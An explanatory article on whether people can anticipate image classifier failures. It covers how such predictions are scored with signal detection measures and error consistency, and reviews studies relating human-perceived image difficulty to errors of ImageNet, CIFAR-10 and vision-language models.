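# Whether People Can Anticipate When Image Classifiers Will Fail

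## What it means to predict a classifier's failure, and how predictions are scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "barn", "flagpole" or "Norwich terrier". People use classifiers to sort photographs, identify species and help read medical scans. Classifiers are usually right, but anyone who relies on one has to judge where it will go wrong, often before seeing its answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on whether a person who is shown a picture can predict that the classifier will mislabel it, and which wrong label it will give. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, give a practical reason for studying this, which is that people should work better with such a system when they can predict its likely failures.

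A failure prediction is a person's judgment that a classifier will mislabel a given image, made before the person sees the classifier's output. To score these predictions, researchers first have to settle what counts as a failure and which question the person was answering.

### What counts as an error

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels. The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, whose settings come from training on labelled examples, and produces a score for every label on its list. Its answer is the label with the highest score, and that score usually also serves as a measure of confidence. A standard classifier always returns a label from its list, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list.

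In much of this research, the list and the pictures come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) count 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts as of August 2014. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used a subset with 1,000 categories, and researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean this subset. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) describes the 2012 version as having 1.3 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for a final test whose labels the organisers withheld. Most published accuracies are measured on the validation images.

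The contest's winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track. A trained person gets about 5% wrong, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). These are top-5 errors, which count an answer as wrong only if the reference label is missing from the five best guesses. The relevant figure for failure prediction is the top-1 error, which is higher because it counts only the single best guess.

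An error is a mismatch between the classifier's answer and the reference label, which can itself be wrong. Each ImageNet photograph has one label, often derived from the search query that found the picture. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set with trained annotators. They found the original label incorrect for about 12% of the images, including the 3.8% that show no object from ImageNet's list of labels. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" is a sidewinder. The two species look nearly identical to a non-expert, and the annotators could confirm the mistake only by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A third of the images need more than one label. For example, a picture labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard and a desk, but the original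 scoring counts "desk" as an error. Published estimates of the share of wrong labels differ, even when they cite the same earlier relabelling project. *Trivial or Impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) cites around 6% from that project, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives about 20%.

These labeling problems matter because good classifiers make most of their errors on images that are not clean, meaning images without a single valid label that was correct from the start. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, disagrees with the original label on about 4,170 of the 48,114 images that show anything on the list. Their accuracy figures imply that only about 890 of those disagreements, roughly a fifth, concern clean images. For GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that makes many more errors,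 the share is about two fifths. If a study keeps the other images in its test, a person who sees a suspension bridge and predicts that the classifier will correctly answer "suspension bridge" may be right about its answer but still be marked wrong because the original label is "pier", so the person's score partly reflects luck.

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, further complicate scoring because they answer in free text. Researchers have to turn each answer into a label before they can call it right or wrong. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave several of these models all 1,000 category names and asked for one name back. The models sometimes replied with a name that was not on the list. When the researchers counted such replies as errors, LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% against the original labels.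 When they matched each such reply to the nearest listed name, it scored 52.7%. The change in scoring rule turned about 9% of the images from failures into successes, and understanding the model better would not have helped a person predict that.

### Four questions that studies run together

"Predicting the AI" can mean at least four things, and they call for different knowledge.

Failure prediction, in the strict sense, means looking at one image and giving a yes-or-no answer about whether the classifier will fail on it. A person can do this well without any idea which incorrect label the classifier will output.

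Predicting which wrong label a classifier will give requires much more than predicting that it will fail, because with 1,000 labels there are 999 ways to be wrong. Someone may feel sure that a classifier will mislabel a barn in thick fog without knowing whether it will answer "boathouse" or "castle". With only two labels, however, the two predictions are nearly the same. In an experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, participants looked at sports photographs and predicted whether a classifier would call each one baseball or not. Anyone who knew the right answer was also predicting whether the classifier would be correct, and the participants who saw only the photographs knew the right answer about 98% of the time. A good result on a two-label task is therefore little evidence that people could pick the wrong answer out of a thousand.

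A person can read a classifier's overall failure rate off a published benchmark without being able to point to one image it will get wrong. Someone else may rank images quite well from safe to risky but believe that the classifier errs once in a hundred times when it errs once in five. They will then predict far too few failures because they underestimate the rate, even though their ranking is sound.

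Deciding whether an output already on the screen is wrong is checking, which requires no foresight. Anyone who can recognise a barn can reject the label "flagpole" on a photograph of one without knowing anything about classifiers. Checking can still be hard. Kisel and colleagues had annotators re-examine images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators' own new labels, showing them answers from several sources without naming the sources. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs. This is useful evidence about labelling, but it has no bearing on whether the same people could have predicted GPT-4o's errors.

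### Why raw accuracy misleads

In a hypothetical case, a classifier mislabels 20 of 100 images, and two people try to predict which ones without seeing its answers. Person A predicts success every time and is right about 80 images. Person B flags 30 images as likely failures, 12 of which are real errors. B is right about those 12 and about 62 of the unflagged images, for a total of 74. A therefore has higher raw accuracy than B, despite identifying none of the errors.

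Two rates distinguish A from B. The detection rate is the share of the classifier's errors that a person predicted, which is zero for A and 60% (12 of 20) for B. The false alarm rate is the share of the classifier's correct answers that the person wrongly predicted would be errors, which is zero for A and 22.5% (18 of 80) for B. Neither rate means much alone, since a person who flagged every image would detect all the errors.

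The standard way to combine them comes from signal detection theory, a model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty from the 1950s. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of a foggy street, where a person hears faint sounds and sees faint shapes, and concludes that somebody is approaching once the combined evidence is strong enough. In failure prediction, each picture gives the viewer a weak or strong impression that the classifier will fail. If the viewer has any insight, these impressions are stronger, on average, for images that the classifier gets wrong. The viewer predicts failure whenever the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion.

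Discriminability, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression for failures and the average impression for successes. The unit is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the impressions scatter. Nobody can observe the impressions directly, but the two rates are enough to work the distance out:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. For Person B, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.225) is −0.76, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.0. A d′ of 0 means that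 the person cannot tell failures from successes.

The formula can't be applied directly to Person A, because both rates are zero and z(0) is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, report that most researchers set d′ to 0 in this case, which is sensible because A detects nothing. They also describe a common correction for extreme rates, which adds half a case to the detections and to the false alarms and one case to each total. For A, this correction gives a misleading d′ of about 0.5, only because the set has four times as many successes as failures. The raw counts are therefore worth checking when someone who hardly ever predicts failure has a small positive d′.

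The same theory gives the criterion a number of its own, c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. At 0 the person leans neither way. A positive c means reluctance to predict failure, and a negative c means readiness. Suppose that B keeps the same insight and changes only the threshold:

| Forecaster | Images flagged | Real errors among them | Detection rate | False alarm rate | c | d′ | Raw accuracy |
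|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | none | 0 | 80% |
| Person B | 30 | 12 | 60% | 22.5% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 74% |
| B, more reluctant | 9 | 5 | 25% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 81% |
| B, readier to flag | 58 | 17 | 85% | 51% | −0.5 | 1.0 | 56% |

B's raw accuracy ranges from 56% to 81% while B's ability to tell the images apart stays the same. With a d′ of 1.0 and an error rate of 20%, even the most accurate criterion gives a raw accuracy of only about 81%, one point more than A gets without looking at the pictures. That criterion is not always the best one to use. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who have reason to flag freely even though bombs are rare, because missing a bomb is far worse than searching a bag needlessly. A person who flags many images may likewise consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm.

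Raw accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of images on which the classifier errs, and in experiments the researchers usually choose the base rate themselves. Glasgow and colleagues built their task from blocks of 20 photographs, of which the classifier, a neural network with a second-stage sorting program on top, got 14 right. Always predicting success would have scored 14 out of 20, or 70%. Participants who saw only the photographs did worse, averaging between 12.0 and 13.4 per block. They may still have had some insight, as Person B does despite falling short of the same kind of baseline. The two rates could show whether they did, which the averages cannot.

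### Predicting the label, and choosing between two

Fidelity is the usual measure for predictions of the label itself. It is the share of trials on which a person correctly predicts the label the classifier gave, whether or not that label was correct. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, distinguish it from accuracy. Someone who predicts "barn" for every image of a barn has perfect accuracy on those images, but poor fidelity if the classifier labels half of them as flagpoles.

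Fidelity depends on the base rate just as raw accuracy does. A person who recognises every picture and always predicts the true label will have a fidelity equal to the classifier's own accuracy, such as 90% for a classifier that is right nine times in ten. Yang and colleagues tested predictions about ResNet-50, a classifier from 2015, on a set they built to contain twice as many errors as correct answers, and there the same policy scores 33%. They treat it as the pure case of belief projection, which means predicting that the classifier will give one's own answer. It is Person A's policy in another form, and its score has been 80%, 70% or 33% depending on the test set. Yang and colleagues therefore report fidelity separately for the trials on which the classifier was right and those on which it was wrong. Pure belief projection scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

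Researchers can also design the problem away. In a two-alternative forced choice the person must pick one of two options, so guessing gives 50%. Show two images side by side, one that the classifier gets right and one that it gets wrong, and ask which is the failure. "Success every time" is no longer a possible answer, and the base rate is fixed at one in two. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory the result ties directly to d′:

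accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the bell curve into the proportion of the curve to its left. The square root of 2 appears because the person now compares two uncertain impressions. The impression from the failing image is higher by d′ on average, but the difference between two independent impressions has √2 times the spread of either one alone. The person chooses correctly whenever that difference is positive. Person B, with a d′ of 1.0, would pick the failing image in about 76% of such pairs. Person A, who has no impressions to compare, would pick it in 50%.

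The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate d′ from the percentage of correct choices. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of ImageNet photographs and asked which was easier for a neural network to classify. People chose correctly in 81.4% of the pairs, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.26. However, each pair combined an image that virtually all of the tested networks had classified correctly with one that virtually all had got wrong. The result therefore doesn't show how well people judge the large group of images in between, on which networks differ. None of the tested networks was later than 2021.

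The conversion does not apply to every task with two options. Yang and colleagues also call their task a two-alternative forced choice, but their participants saw one target image and chose between two labels for it. Participants could favour the true label on every trial, just as A favours success, so their score still mixes discriminability with this bias. Choices between two images can also be biased, since people sometimes prefer one position to the other.

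d′ has assumptions of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if the impressions follow a bell curve for failures and for successes alike, with the same spread in both. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal spread particularly doubtful, and yes-or-no answers cannot test it. Ratings can. If people say how likely a failure is on a scale of, say, one to six, the researcher can place the threshold at each step in turn and see how detections trade against false alarms throughout. Few conclusions about failure prediction will hang on the second decimal of a d′, but a modest difference between two groups with very different criteria could be an artefact of unequal spreads.

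### Error consistency

Unlike the measures so far, which compare a forecast with an outcome, error consistency compares two sets of outcomes. It is relevant here because people tend to expect a classifier to fail on images they find hard themselves, and this expectation is accurate only to the extent that the classifier errs on the images people get wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap, κ (kappa), adapted from a statistic for agreement between human raters.

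Two observers, human or machine, label the same images. Their observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Some of that would arise by chance, because two observers who are nearly always right will nearly always be right together. If their accuracies are p1 and p2 and their errors are unrelated, then

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

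Suppose a person labels 90% of the images correctly and a classifier 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. If they are actually right together or wrong together on 82% of the images, κ is 0.08 divided by 0.26, or about 0.31. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, a κ of 1 means errors on exactly the same images, and a negative κ means that each tends to fail where the other succeeds. κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two observers who both mislabel a barn count as agreeing even if one answers "flagpole" and the other "castle". It is therefore relevant to predicting whether a classifier will fail, but not which label it will give.

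*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the two accuracies are equal, κ is the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the overlap. When the accuracies differ, the maximum possible κ is lower. If people get 95% of a set right and a classifier gets 70%, κ cannot exceed about 0.22, even if the classifier fails on every image that people get wrong. If only one of the two makes errors, κ is 0, and if neither does, it is undefined. A low κ between highly accurate people and a less accurate classifier may therefore mostly reflect the gap in accuracy.

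Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 images, which is more images than many experiments with human observers use. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for recent vision models, reports values between people and models that range from 0.15 to 0.45, so an interval that wide covers two thirds of that range. When Klein and colleagues rechecked published comparisons, they found that many of the reported differences between models were statistically insignificant, but the broader gap between people and machines remained.

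## Image difficulty for people as a predictor of classifier errors

Error consistency can only compare people with a classifier if people make mistakes, and they make few on clear photographs of everyday objects when they have unlimited time. Some of these photographs are still harder than others. People may recognise one mug at a glance but need several seconds for another that is half hidden in shadow. If a classifier tends to fail on the images that take people longer, then noticing that an image is hard helps to predict failures, even for someone who knows nothing about classifiers. Researchers can check this without asking people about classifiers, by measuring how hard each image is for people and comparing the results with the classifier's errors.

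Some researchers measure difficulty from behaviour, such as how long people take or how many of them give the wrong label. Others ask people to rate an image by eye. These measures can disagree. A person who confidently calls a deer a horse adds to the picture's measured difficulty but would not have rated it as hard. A picture of someone holding up a printed photograph of a bird looks odd, but most people would recognise the bird at once. Behavioural measures also pool the responses of many people, and some depend on knowing the correct label. They therefore show how much human difficulty reveals about a classifier's errors, but a single viewer may be able to use only part of that information. Meding and colleagues tested people's explicit judgment instead, by asking them which picture a network would find easier.

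### Search time and viewing time

One behavioural measure of image difficulty is the time people need to find an object. Ionescu, Alexe and colleagues (2017), in *How hard can it be?*, collected these times for 11,540 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, which covers 20 kinds of object, such as boats, cats and chairs. Annotators read a question, such as whether the next image contained a chair, and clicked to see the image. They clicked again once they had decided, which hid the image and stopped the clock, and then answered yes or no. Each image had two questions, one with the correct answer yes and one with the correct answer no, and three people answered each. The researchers discarded times above 20 seconds, rescaled the rest to remove differences between quick and slow annotators, and averaged them for each image. They added a penalty for wrong answers.

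People largely agreed about which images were slow. The average annotator put about 80% of image pairs in the same order as the group did. Slow images tended to contain many objects of several kinds, often small or away from the centre. These visible properties explain only part of the ranking. A formula combining seven such properties ordered about 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

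Ionescu and colleagues compared people with a classifier only at the level of whole classes. They used published results for a convolutional network, the standard kind of image classifier at the time. Its score for each class was average precision, which is high when the network ranks images that contain the object above those that don't. The six classes people were slowest to find (sofa, bottle, television, dining table, chair and potted plant) had a mean score of 66%, against 89% for the other fourteen. Across all 20 classes, the rank correlation between search speed and score works out at about 0.74. Among the exceptions, cows were fairly quick to find but scored only 76%, while trains ranked in the middle for search speed but had the highest score. A person could use this pattern to guess that a classifier will do worse on chairs than on aeroplanes, but not to guess which of two photographs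 of chairs it is more likely to get wrong.

Search time also combines the time taken to find an object with the time taken to recognise it. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023), removed most of the searching by cropping each photograph around its object. Participants saw the image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern that interrupts further visual processing. Only the 10-second exposure was long enough for the eyes to move to a second point. Participants then chose the object from a list of 50 household items, with no time limit. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice. The researchers measured an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, which is the shortest duration at which most people recognise it, and by a finer score, the number of wrong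 answers among its 42 responses.

The final set had 4,771 images, about half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that people took in their own homes, designed to avoid the usual backgrounds and viewpoints. ResNet-50's accuracy fell sharply as the viewing time people needed rose. It was right on 94.4% of the ImageNet photographs that most people recognised after 17 milliseconds, on about 85% of those that needed 100 or 150 milliseconds, and on 64.7% of those that needed 10 seconds. On ObjectNet its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 27.0% over the same range. People who took the test in a laboratory were nearly always right after 10 seconds, even on the hardest images.

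The drop was smaller for some models than for others. The accuracies below are for the images with the shortest (17 ms) and longest (10 s) minimum viewing times:

| Model | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 49.0% | 76.1% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 93.8% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 30.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
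| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 96.9% | 85.5% | 94.0% | 57.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.6% | 48.6% | 88.9% | 33.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 98.1% | 73.9% | 96.6% | 70.1% |

SWSL ResNeXt-101, which learned partly from a very large collection of loosely labelled web images, has the smallest drop on the ImageNet photographs. The largest version of CLIP, a 2021 vision-language model that learned by matching pictures to captions, has the smallest drop on ObjectNet. The comparison between families isn't quite even, because Mayo and colleagues gave nearly all the other models, but not CLIP, extra training on ImageNet photographs of the 50 objects. This may explain some of CLIP's weakness on ImageNet's hard images and some of its consistency across the two collections.

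Mayo and colleagues conclude that in most model families, larger models do not close the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet on hard images. Their figures for the ResNets support this. Going from 18 layers to 152 narrowed the gap from 18 percentage points to 8 on the images people recognize quickest, but widened it from 28 to 42 on those they recognize slowest. Accuracy on the slowest images still rose, by 24 points on ImageNet and 10 on ObjectNet. Among the transformer-based CLIP models, going from the smallest to the largest more than doubled accuracy on ObjectNet's slowest images and cut the gap on the slowest images from 15 points to 4.

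The largest CLIP model made fewer errors than ResNet-50, but its errors still fell mainly on images that take people longer to recognise. It mislabelled 3.4% of the ObjectNet images that people recognised fastest and 29.9% of those they recognised slowest.

It is hard to say why people take longer to recognize some images than others. Mayo and colleagues saw more unusual examples, awkward lighting and partly hidden objects among the hard images. But when they checked 16 properties that other researchers had annotated on ImageNet, including pose, background and brightness, they found no clear trend with viewing time. For example, annotators had marked pose in 21% of the images people recognized most quickly and 23% of those they recognized most slowly. A checklist of visible faults therefore would not reproduce difficulty, so a forecaster who wanted to use difficulty would have to rely on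 an overall impression of the image.

### How many people get an image wrong

A simpler measure is to count how many people mislabel an image. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, deer and ship. Sixty students took part. Each labelled 1,000 of the 10,000 test images without a time limit, so that every image received six answers. The number of wrong answers, from none to six, gives seven levels of difficulty:

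| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who were wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Images | 7,929 | 1,247 | 398 | 212 | 121 | 64 | 29 |

The students averaged 93.9% correct. Ho-Phuoc compared them with five networks, from LeNet, a simple design for reading handwritten characters (80.9%), to a wide residual network (97.0%). The accuracy of all five fell as the difficulty level rose, but less steeply than the students' accuracy. From level 4 upwards, even LeNet did better than the students. This comparison is biased in the networks' favour, because the levels are defined by the students' mistakes, so the students' accuracy has to fall from 100% at level 1 to zero at level 7. Most of the hardest images showed animals that are easily confused with similar ones, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses. Few were blurred or noisy.

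These counts allow difficulty to be scored as if it were a forecast. The wide residual network made about 304 errors on the 10,000 images. A forecaster who flagged all 2,071 images that at least one of the six students got wrong would catch about 196 of those errors, a detection rate of 64%. The false alarm rate would be 19%, and d′ would be about 1.2. For the two other residual networks that Ho-Phuoc tested, the same rule gives a d′ of about 1.0. Human difficulty therefore separates failures from successes about as well as Person B did in the earlier example.

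The network mislabelled 9.5% of the flagged images and 1.4% of the rest, so it was more likely to fail on images that people found difficult. But there were so many easy images that the lower rate still produced about 108 errors, more than a third of the total, on images that all six students labelled correctly. No forecast based on these students' mistakes could have predicted those errors. The rule also requires the correct labels to count the students' mistakes, and a real forecaster wouldn't have them.

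### Annotation time and agreement

Annotation time and agreement among annotators can indicate how difficult an image is for people, even when the correct label is unknown. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (AAAI 2025), Liu, Wei and colleagues used both measures to rank CIFAR-10 images by difficulty for people. They also ranked the images by difficulty for machines and compared how human and machine accuracy changed along each ranking.

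Their thirteen classifiers learned from 40,000 images with labels from annotators who were right only about 82% of the time. All thirteen ended up more accurate than the annotators, at 84.5% to 90.0%. For the human ranking, the researchers turned to CIFAR-10H, a set of at least 47 human labels for each image, with response times. They took the average time per image and, as a measure of disagreement, the entropy of the labels:

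entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. If everyone answers "cat", the entropy is 0. If half answer "cat" and half "dog", it is about 0.69, and it rises further as the answers spread over more labels.

Response time is a coarse measure of image difficulty in this collection. According to *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), about 69% of the 514,200 responses took between one and two seconds. Finding the right label among ten arranged around the image and moving the mouse to it plausibly took about a second, and only the remaining time was spent on recognition.

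Even so, Liu and colleagues found that human and machine accuracy both fell markedly on images that people took longer to label or disagreed about more. Human accuracy, however, hardly depended on machine difficulty, measured by how confident the classifiers were or how many of them were right. In linear fits, human accuracy rises from about 70% at the lowest machine confidence to 81% at the highest (a slope of 0.11), and from 68% at the lowest share of correct classifiers to 76% at the highest (a slope of 0.08).

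The paper contrasts these slopes with a slope of 1.00 for the machines, but that figure should be disregarded because it probably comes from comparing the machines' accuracy with itself. The fitted line for the machines also has an intercept of zero to fifteen decimal places, and real data almost never fall so exactly on a line.

The human slopes show that images hard for people tend to be hard for machines, while images hard for machines are only slightly harder than usual for people. One would expect this if machines fail on most kinds of image that people find hard and also fail for reasons that don't affect people. Ho-Phuoc's counts fit that explanation, since the classifiers had a much higher error rate on the images that students missed but made a large share of their errors on other images. A forecaster can therefore reasonably flag a hard-looking image, but an easy-looking image is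 only weak evidence that the classifier will be right. These findings call for some caution because the classifiers learned from human labels with many mistakes. Those mistakes are probably most common on the kinds of image people find hard, which could make the machines' difficulties resemble people's more than they would after training on correct labels.

Mayo and colleagues found a similar limit when they recorded how early in training a ResNet-50 began to classify each image correctly. Among images that the finished network got right, people tended to need longer viewing times for those it had learned late. There was no such relation among the images it got wrong, so by this measure the ones that were easy for people were as difficult for the network as the ones that were hard for people.

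### Ratings of atypicality

A person looking at a new picture has no response times or label counts, so they can only judge it by eye. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perspective*, collected such judgments by asking people to rate how atypical an image was of its class, on a seven-point scale from highly typical to highly atypical. Raters saw the image with its proposed label, next to other images of the class and images that looked similar. Those who gave a rating above the midpoint also picked reasons from a list. Six of the researchers rated 6,000 images and crowd workers rated another 4,000, and together they identified 1,925 as atypical.

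Images were atypical mostly because of their content. In a sample of 220 atypical images, 60% showed the object in an unusual context, such as a muffin served in a glass, and 36% showed it in a different medium from most images of its class. Poor lighting and low resolution were much less common reasons. Atypicality differs from the difficulty that search time measures, because a muffin in a glass may be odd without being hard to find or name.

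Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft on the atypical images and report that the services had serious trouble with them. They also trained three networks and judged that the parts of the images that most affected the outputs largely matched the reasons people had given. These findings give some support to the idea that people can predict classifier errors by eye, but the study's design makes them weaker evidence than the behavioural results. Before anyone rated an image, software had removed those that simple classifiers labelled reliably and ranked the rest by a neural network's measure of how unusual they were, so the raters were choosing among images already selected as difficult. They also had reference images for comparison, which someone who sees a single image does not.

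### Predicting human errors from a network

A classifier's output can also be used to predict people's errors. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) showed people photographs of animals for 17 milliseconds and asked them to choose among 16 kinds. The researchers tried to predict which answers would be wrong from the score that a "robust" ResNet-50 gave to the correct label. A robust network is one whose training included images with small changes designed to mislead it.

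People were wrong more often on images with lower scores from the network. If one correct and one incorrect human answer are drawn at random, the correct one is for the image with the higher score about 72% of the time. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. The score from an ordinary ResNet-50 predicted human errors less well. The measures that Mayo and colleagues had tried, including the stage of training at which a network learned an image, also predicted them less well, even when Talbot and colleagues combined those measures.

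The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems at odds with the finding that machine confidence is a poor predictor of human accuracy. Liu and colleagues used each classifier's confidence in its own answer, which can be high when the answer is wrong, whereas Talbot and colleagues used the score for the correct label. The 17-millisecond flashes also caused people to make errors that they would not make with a longer look. Robust training made a large difference too, and it mattered more than accuracy. Versions of the network from early in its training classified images less accurately but predicted human errors nearly as well as later versions. If robust networks have trouble with more of the same images as people do, human difficulty may predict their errors better than it predicts those of ordinary networks. This is an inference, since Talbot and colleagues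 predicted people's errors from the network and did not try the reverse.

### Vision-language models

CLIP is the only vision-language model for which these experiments report accuracy by human difficulty. The closest measurements on newer models come from visual puzzles. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) compares people with models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer versions have since replaced, on the same tasks. In one task, participants looked for the one geometric drawing out of six that broke a rule the other five followed. Models were less accurate on the rules that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.73 across 37 rules. In another task, participants judged whether two rotated shapes were the same or mirror images. The correlation between human time and model accuracy was −0.88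 across rotation angles up to 90 degrees. People slowed down on the harder items but lost much less accuracy than the models.

These correlations are high partly because each point averages many trials of one type, which removes the variation between individual images that a forecaster would face. They also depend on what the model can do. When Budny and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 with tools for cropping and rotating images, it was almost perfect on the rotation task, so the angles that slowed people down no longer predicted failure. In a counting task, giving overlapping shapes different colours made the models more accurate without making people reliably faster or more accurate, so human response times would not have predicted the improvement.

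On some tasks, human difficulty barely helps predict classifier errors because people find every item easy. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that no tested model could read certain English words whose letters had been fused together, while people read all the items almost perfectly and noticed no real difference between those that were harder and easier for the models. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), people counting the legs of animals in altered pictures were right 72% of the time after seeing a picture for 0.2 seconds and 97% of the time after two seconds, while the models were right about 2% of the time. Since people were usually right after 0.2 seconds, a difficulty measure based on viewing time would class many of these pictures as fairly easy.

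## Experiments asking which photographs will be misclassified

People's mistakes and response times show how much a sense of difficulty could help them predict a classifier's errors, but nobody in those experiments had to make predictions. In two other studies, researchers showed people ordinary photographs and asked which ones a machine would get wrong. People answered well in both, but the studies relied on photographs from the extremes of difficulty, so the results cover a narrower range of images than a classifier would normally be given.

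### Trivial and impossible images

Meding and colleagues arrived at the question by comparing networks. They trained many versions of one network, changing settings such as the order of the training images or the random starting values, and the versions kept failing on the same images. They then compared 11 existing models of very different design, including a vision transformer; SqueezeNet, a heavily compressed network; a network that classifies an image from small patches regardless of how they fit together; and CLIP. On average the models labelled 68.9% of ImageNet's validation images correctly.

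Meding and colleagues call an image "trivial" if all the models, or all but one, classify it correctly, and "impossible" if all, or all but one, get it wrong. They found that 46.0% of the images were trivial, 11.5% were impossible, and the remaining 42.5% were in between. If every image were equally hard and the models' errors were unrelated, only about 10% of the images would be trivial, and about three out of 50,000 would be impossible. The models therefore make many of their errors on the same images, so a person could in principle predict many failures without knowing which model was in use.

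Meding and colleagues asked nine observers which photograph in each of 149 pairs would be easier for a network to classify. In each pair, every network had classified one photograph correctly and the other incorrectly. The observers saw no labels and worked at their own pace. They chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, with individual scores ranging from 72% to 89%. Someone guessing at random would score 72% or higher only about once in 20 million attempts.

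The observers also tended to make mistakes on the same pairs, with error consistency between two observers averaging 0.59. At their level of accuracy, this means that when one observer chose the wrong photograph, another did so about two thirds of the time, compared with 19% if their mistakes had been unrelated. They evidently relied on similar impressions, and certain images misled most of them, so a vote among several people would correct few of these mistakes.

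Nine observers are enough to show that some people have this ability, but not how common it is. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 86% for the average score, although they were not really a random sample. Only two knew nothing about research on convolutional networks, and four more knew about such networks but not about the purpose of the experiment. Meding and colleagues conclude from the two who knew nothing about this research that even people without machine learning experience can make these predictions. Both did clearly better than chance, since nobody scored below 72%.

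### Visible cues

In a follow-up experiment, eight observers described 100 trivial, 100 impossible and 100 in-between images instead of making predictions. For each image, they said how many categories of object it contained, whether it had a main category, and whether the orientation, position, size or viewpoint was unusual. Meding and colleagues then compared these answers with model accuracy, the share of models that had labelled the image correctly. For the main analysis, they removed images with known label errors and kept equal numbers of each type, which left 57 of each.

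Images with more categories of object tended to have lower model accuracy, with a correlation of −0.37. The other two questions gave these averages:

| Observers' answer | Mean model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clear main category | 0.64 |
| Perhaps a main category | 0.44 |
| No main category | 0.37 |
| Normal presentation | 0.61 |
| Slightly odd presentation | 0.55 |
| Very odd presentation | 0.34 |

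All three cues point in the expected direction, but none is strong. The number of categories accounts for about 14% of the variation in model accuracy (a correlation of −0.37). Observers also differed in what they considered odd. Their agreement was 0.33 for presentation and 0.50 for the main category, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The accuracies in the table would be higher for ImageNet as a whole, because impossible images made up a third of this sample.

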